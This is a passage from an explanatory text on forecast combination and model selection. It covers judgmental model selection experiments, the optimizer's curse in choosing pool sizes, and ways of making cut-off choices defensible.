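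Chile and Taiwan have the same average score, 2.3, so the formula gives both a coefficient of about 0.68. The published coefficients are 0.70 for Chile and 0.60 for Taiwan, which suggests that Li and Ruan made some further judgement. The method did worst for Taiwan, with a scaled error of 7.8, against 0.35 for a naive forecast. Even so, Li and Ruan came first in the competition for point forecasts. Their success supports the whole procedure, including these judgements, but is only weak evidence for the choice of 80 per cent.

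### How well do people choose models?

Many companies let managers pick a forecasting model by looking at charts. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) tested how well this works. In the experiment, 693 people, mostly students but including 90 practitioners, each chose models for 32 monthly series. The four options were exponential smoothing models with or without a trend and with or without a seasonal pattern.

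About half the participants looked at the forecasts from each model and picked one. The others said whether the series had a trend and whether it had a seasonal pattern, and the software used the matching model. Petropoulos and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the next 12 months of data, which the participants had not seen.

They picked the series by hand so that the model with the lowest AIC was the most accurate for exactly half of them. Across all 1,428 monthly series in the competition that supplied the data, the lowest-AIC model was the most accurate for only 36 per cent, so the test somewhat favoured AIC. The table gives average errors; lower is better.

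| Method | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 24.52 | 1.104 |
| Model with the lowest AIC | 24.59 | 0.971 |
| One person picks a model | 23.48 | 1.031 |
| One person identifies trend and seasonality | 23.30 | 0.982 |
| Equal-weight average of all four models | 21.96 | 0.985 |
| Akaike weights | 23.39 | 0.931 |
| Average of the two models with the lowest AIC | 23.12 | 0.921 |
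| Average of the AIC choice and one person's choice | 22.93 | 0.930 |
| Five people's choices, averaged | 21.68 | 0.903 |

Individual judgement was about as good as selection by AIC, with a lower percentage error but a slightly higher scaled error. Answering the two questions worked better than choosing directly from the forecasts.

People picked the most accurate model less often than AIC did, at least when they chose directly, but both groups avoided the worst model more often than AIC did. One reason may be that AIC favoured models without a trend. It selected one for 78 per cent of the series, although such models were the most accurate for only 56 per cent. People chose them about half the time.

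Another possible reason is that people look at the forecast itself and can reject one that looks implausible, which selection by AIC can't do. *Forecast selection and representativeness* (2023) develops a statistical criterion from this idea. The criterion compares forecasts with past values of the series, so a forecaster can judge them before the outcomes are known. In tests on many series, selecting models this way could improve accuracy.

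Averaging several people's choices gave the best results. If three of five people choose model A and two choose model B, the combined forecast gives A a weight of 0.6 and B 0.4. Their choices determine both the pool and the weights, so nobody has to set a cut-off. Using only the model with the most votes was less accurate, although on average it still beat selection by AIC.

This weakens the objection to subjective choices, because averaging makes the result depend less on any one person. Practitioners also did no better than students on most measures, and differences between participants explained far less of the variation in error than differences between series did. The main drawback is that few companies can ask five people to look at every product. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest doing this only for products that are both important and hard to forecast.

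An analyst working alone can apply the same idea by averaging over reasonable choices instead of defending one. Suppose cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 forecasts all seem sensible. Averaging the three pools' forecasts gives each of the top five forecasts a weight of 0.117, each of the next five 0.05, and each of the next ten 0.017. The weights then fall gradually with rank instead of dropping from full to zero at a single cut-off.

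### Why the best pool looks better than it is

An analyst who can't justify a cut-off in advance may try many and keep the one with the lowest validation error. As with choosing a single model, the validation error of the chosen pool will usually understate its error on new data, because the choice partly reflects luck. This bias grows with the number of pools compared.

Suppose every pool has a true mean squared error of 100. In the validation period, chance raises or lowers each pool's error relative to the others, with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the lowest error an analyst should expect to find.

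| Pools compared | Expected error of the winner | Its expected error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 96.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 100 |
| 30 | 91.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 100 |

The best of 30 pools appears 8 per cent better than it is. If one of the other pools is the average of all the forecasts, the analyst will probably report a sizeable improvement over that average and then see none on new data.

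A standard deviation of 4 is realistic for 36 months of validation data. It is roughly what a correlation of 0.985 between the pools' errors would produce, and that correlation is plausible for pools that share most of their members. With 12 months, the standard deviation would be about 7, and the best of 30 pools would look 14 per cent better than it is. The calculation assumes that luck is independent across pools, so it overstates the problem when some pools are almost identical.

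Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In a 2007 correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow. With two equally good pools and the same amount of luck as in the table, the winner looks 2.3 points better than it is. If one pool is truly 10 points better than the other, the winner looks only 0.5 points too good, because the better pool nearly always wins.

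The curse therefore does most harm when several pools are equally good. Any choice is then as accurate as another, but the analyst will believe that the search produced a gain. A company can then end up maintaining a complicated procedure that does no better than a plain average.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. Suppose the validation errors of 30 pools have a standard deviation of 5, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 25 and 16, so real differences account for 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the variance. The analyst should then expect a pool that appears 10 points better than the average pool to be about 3.6 points better.

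If luck affects every pool equally, the same pool still comes first after this adjustment, but the adjustment changes how much improvement the analyst can claim and therefore whether it is worth the extra work.

The same problem arises when an analyst estimates weights and scores them on the same data. Li and Ruan used data from 2018 and 2019 to choose their models and set the weights, then compared combinations on the same two years. A LASSO combination had a percentage error of 9.6 per cent, against 16.1 per cent for the simple average. Some of that gap may be real, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

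### What a defensible choice shows

An analyst can rarely prove that a cut-off is best, but can show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky or convenient choice.

The first step is to fix the rules before the test, including the candidate set, what counts as a duplicate, the criterion and the measure of success. Ray and colleagues did this before their final test of COVID-19 forecasts. In that test, training no longer helped when forecasting cases.

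The test also needs a final period that played no part in the choice. The analyst should use it only once, because changing the cut-off after seeing the result and then trying again turns the final period into another validation period.

Short records make this difficult. Petropoulos and colleagues note that product life cycles are getting shorter, so a forecaster may not have enough data to set aside even one validation period. A company with many short series could choose the rule on half of its products and test it on the other half. The products may have been through the same recession or shortage, so the test could be less independent than one on the same number of unrelated products. Still, testing on a single product's final year would seldom provide enough data to detect a small gain.

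Plotting the error for every pool size, as Kourentzes and colleagues did for wine sales, shows how much the cut-off matters. If the error is 92 for a pool of six and stays between 91 and 93 up to a pool of 20, the exact cut-off is unimportant, and the analyst can choose a small pool to save work. If the error is 88 for a pool of seven but 94 for pools of six and eight, the dip is probably luck. The analyst should plot validation data when choosing the pool, and can redraw the plot with data from the final period to see whether the shape has lasted.

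Results under other criteria and error measures are just as informative. In the experiment on choosing models, the equal-weight average of all four models came second of the nine methods by percentage error but seventh by scaled error, so reporting only one measure could have made it look either excellent or poor. When the measures disagree, the analyst has to explain which one better reflects the harm a bad forecast does. For a manufacturer, that harm may include disrupted production plans. Kourentzes and colleagues point out that frequent changes of model can cause such disruption and make users trust the forecasts less, so a slightly less accurate but steadier forecast may be better.

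Finally, the modeller should compare the chosen pool with the average and the median of all the candidate forecasts. Comparing it only with the best single model isn't enough, since nearly any sensible combination may beat that model. The average shows whether choosing members helped, and the median shows whether ignoring extreme forecasts would have done as well. If the final errors are 96 for the chosen pool, 100 for the average and 95 for the median, the pool has improved on the average, but the modeller has little reason to prefer it to the median, which needs no track record or cut-off.
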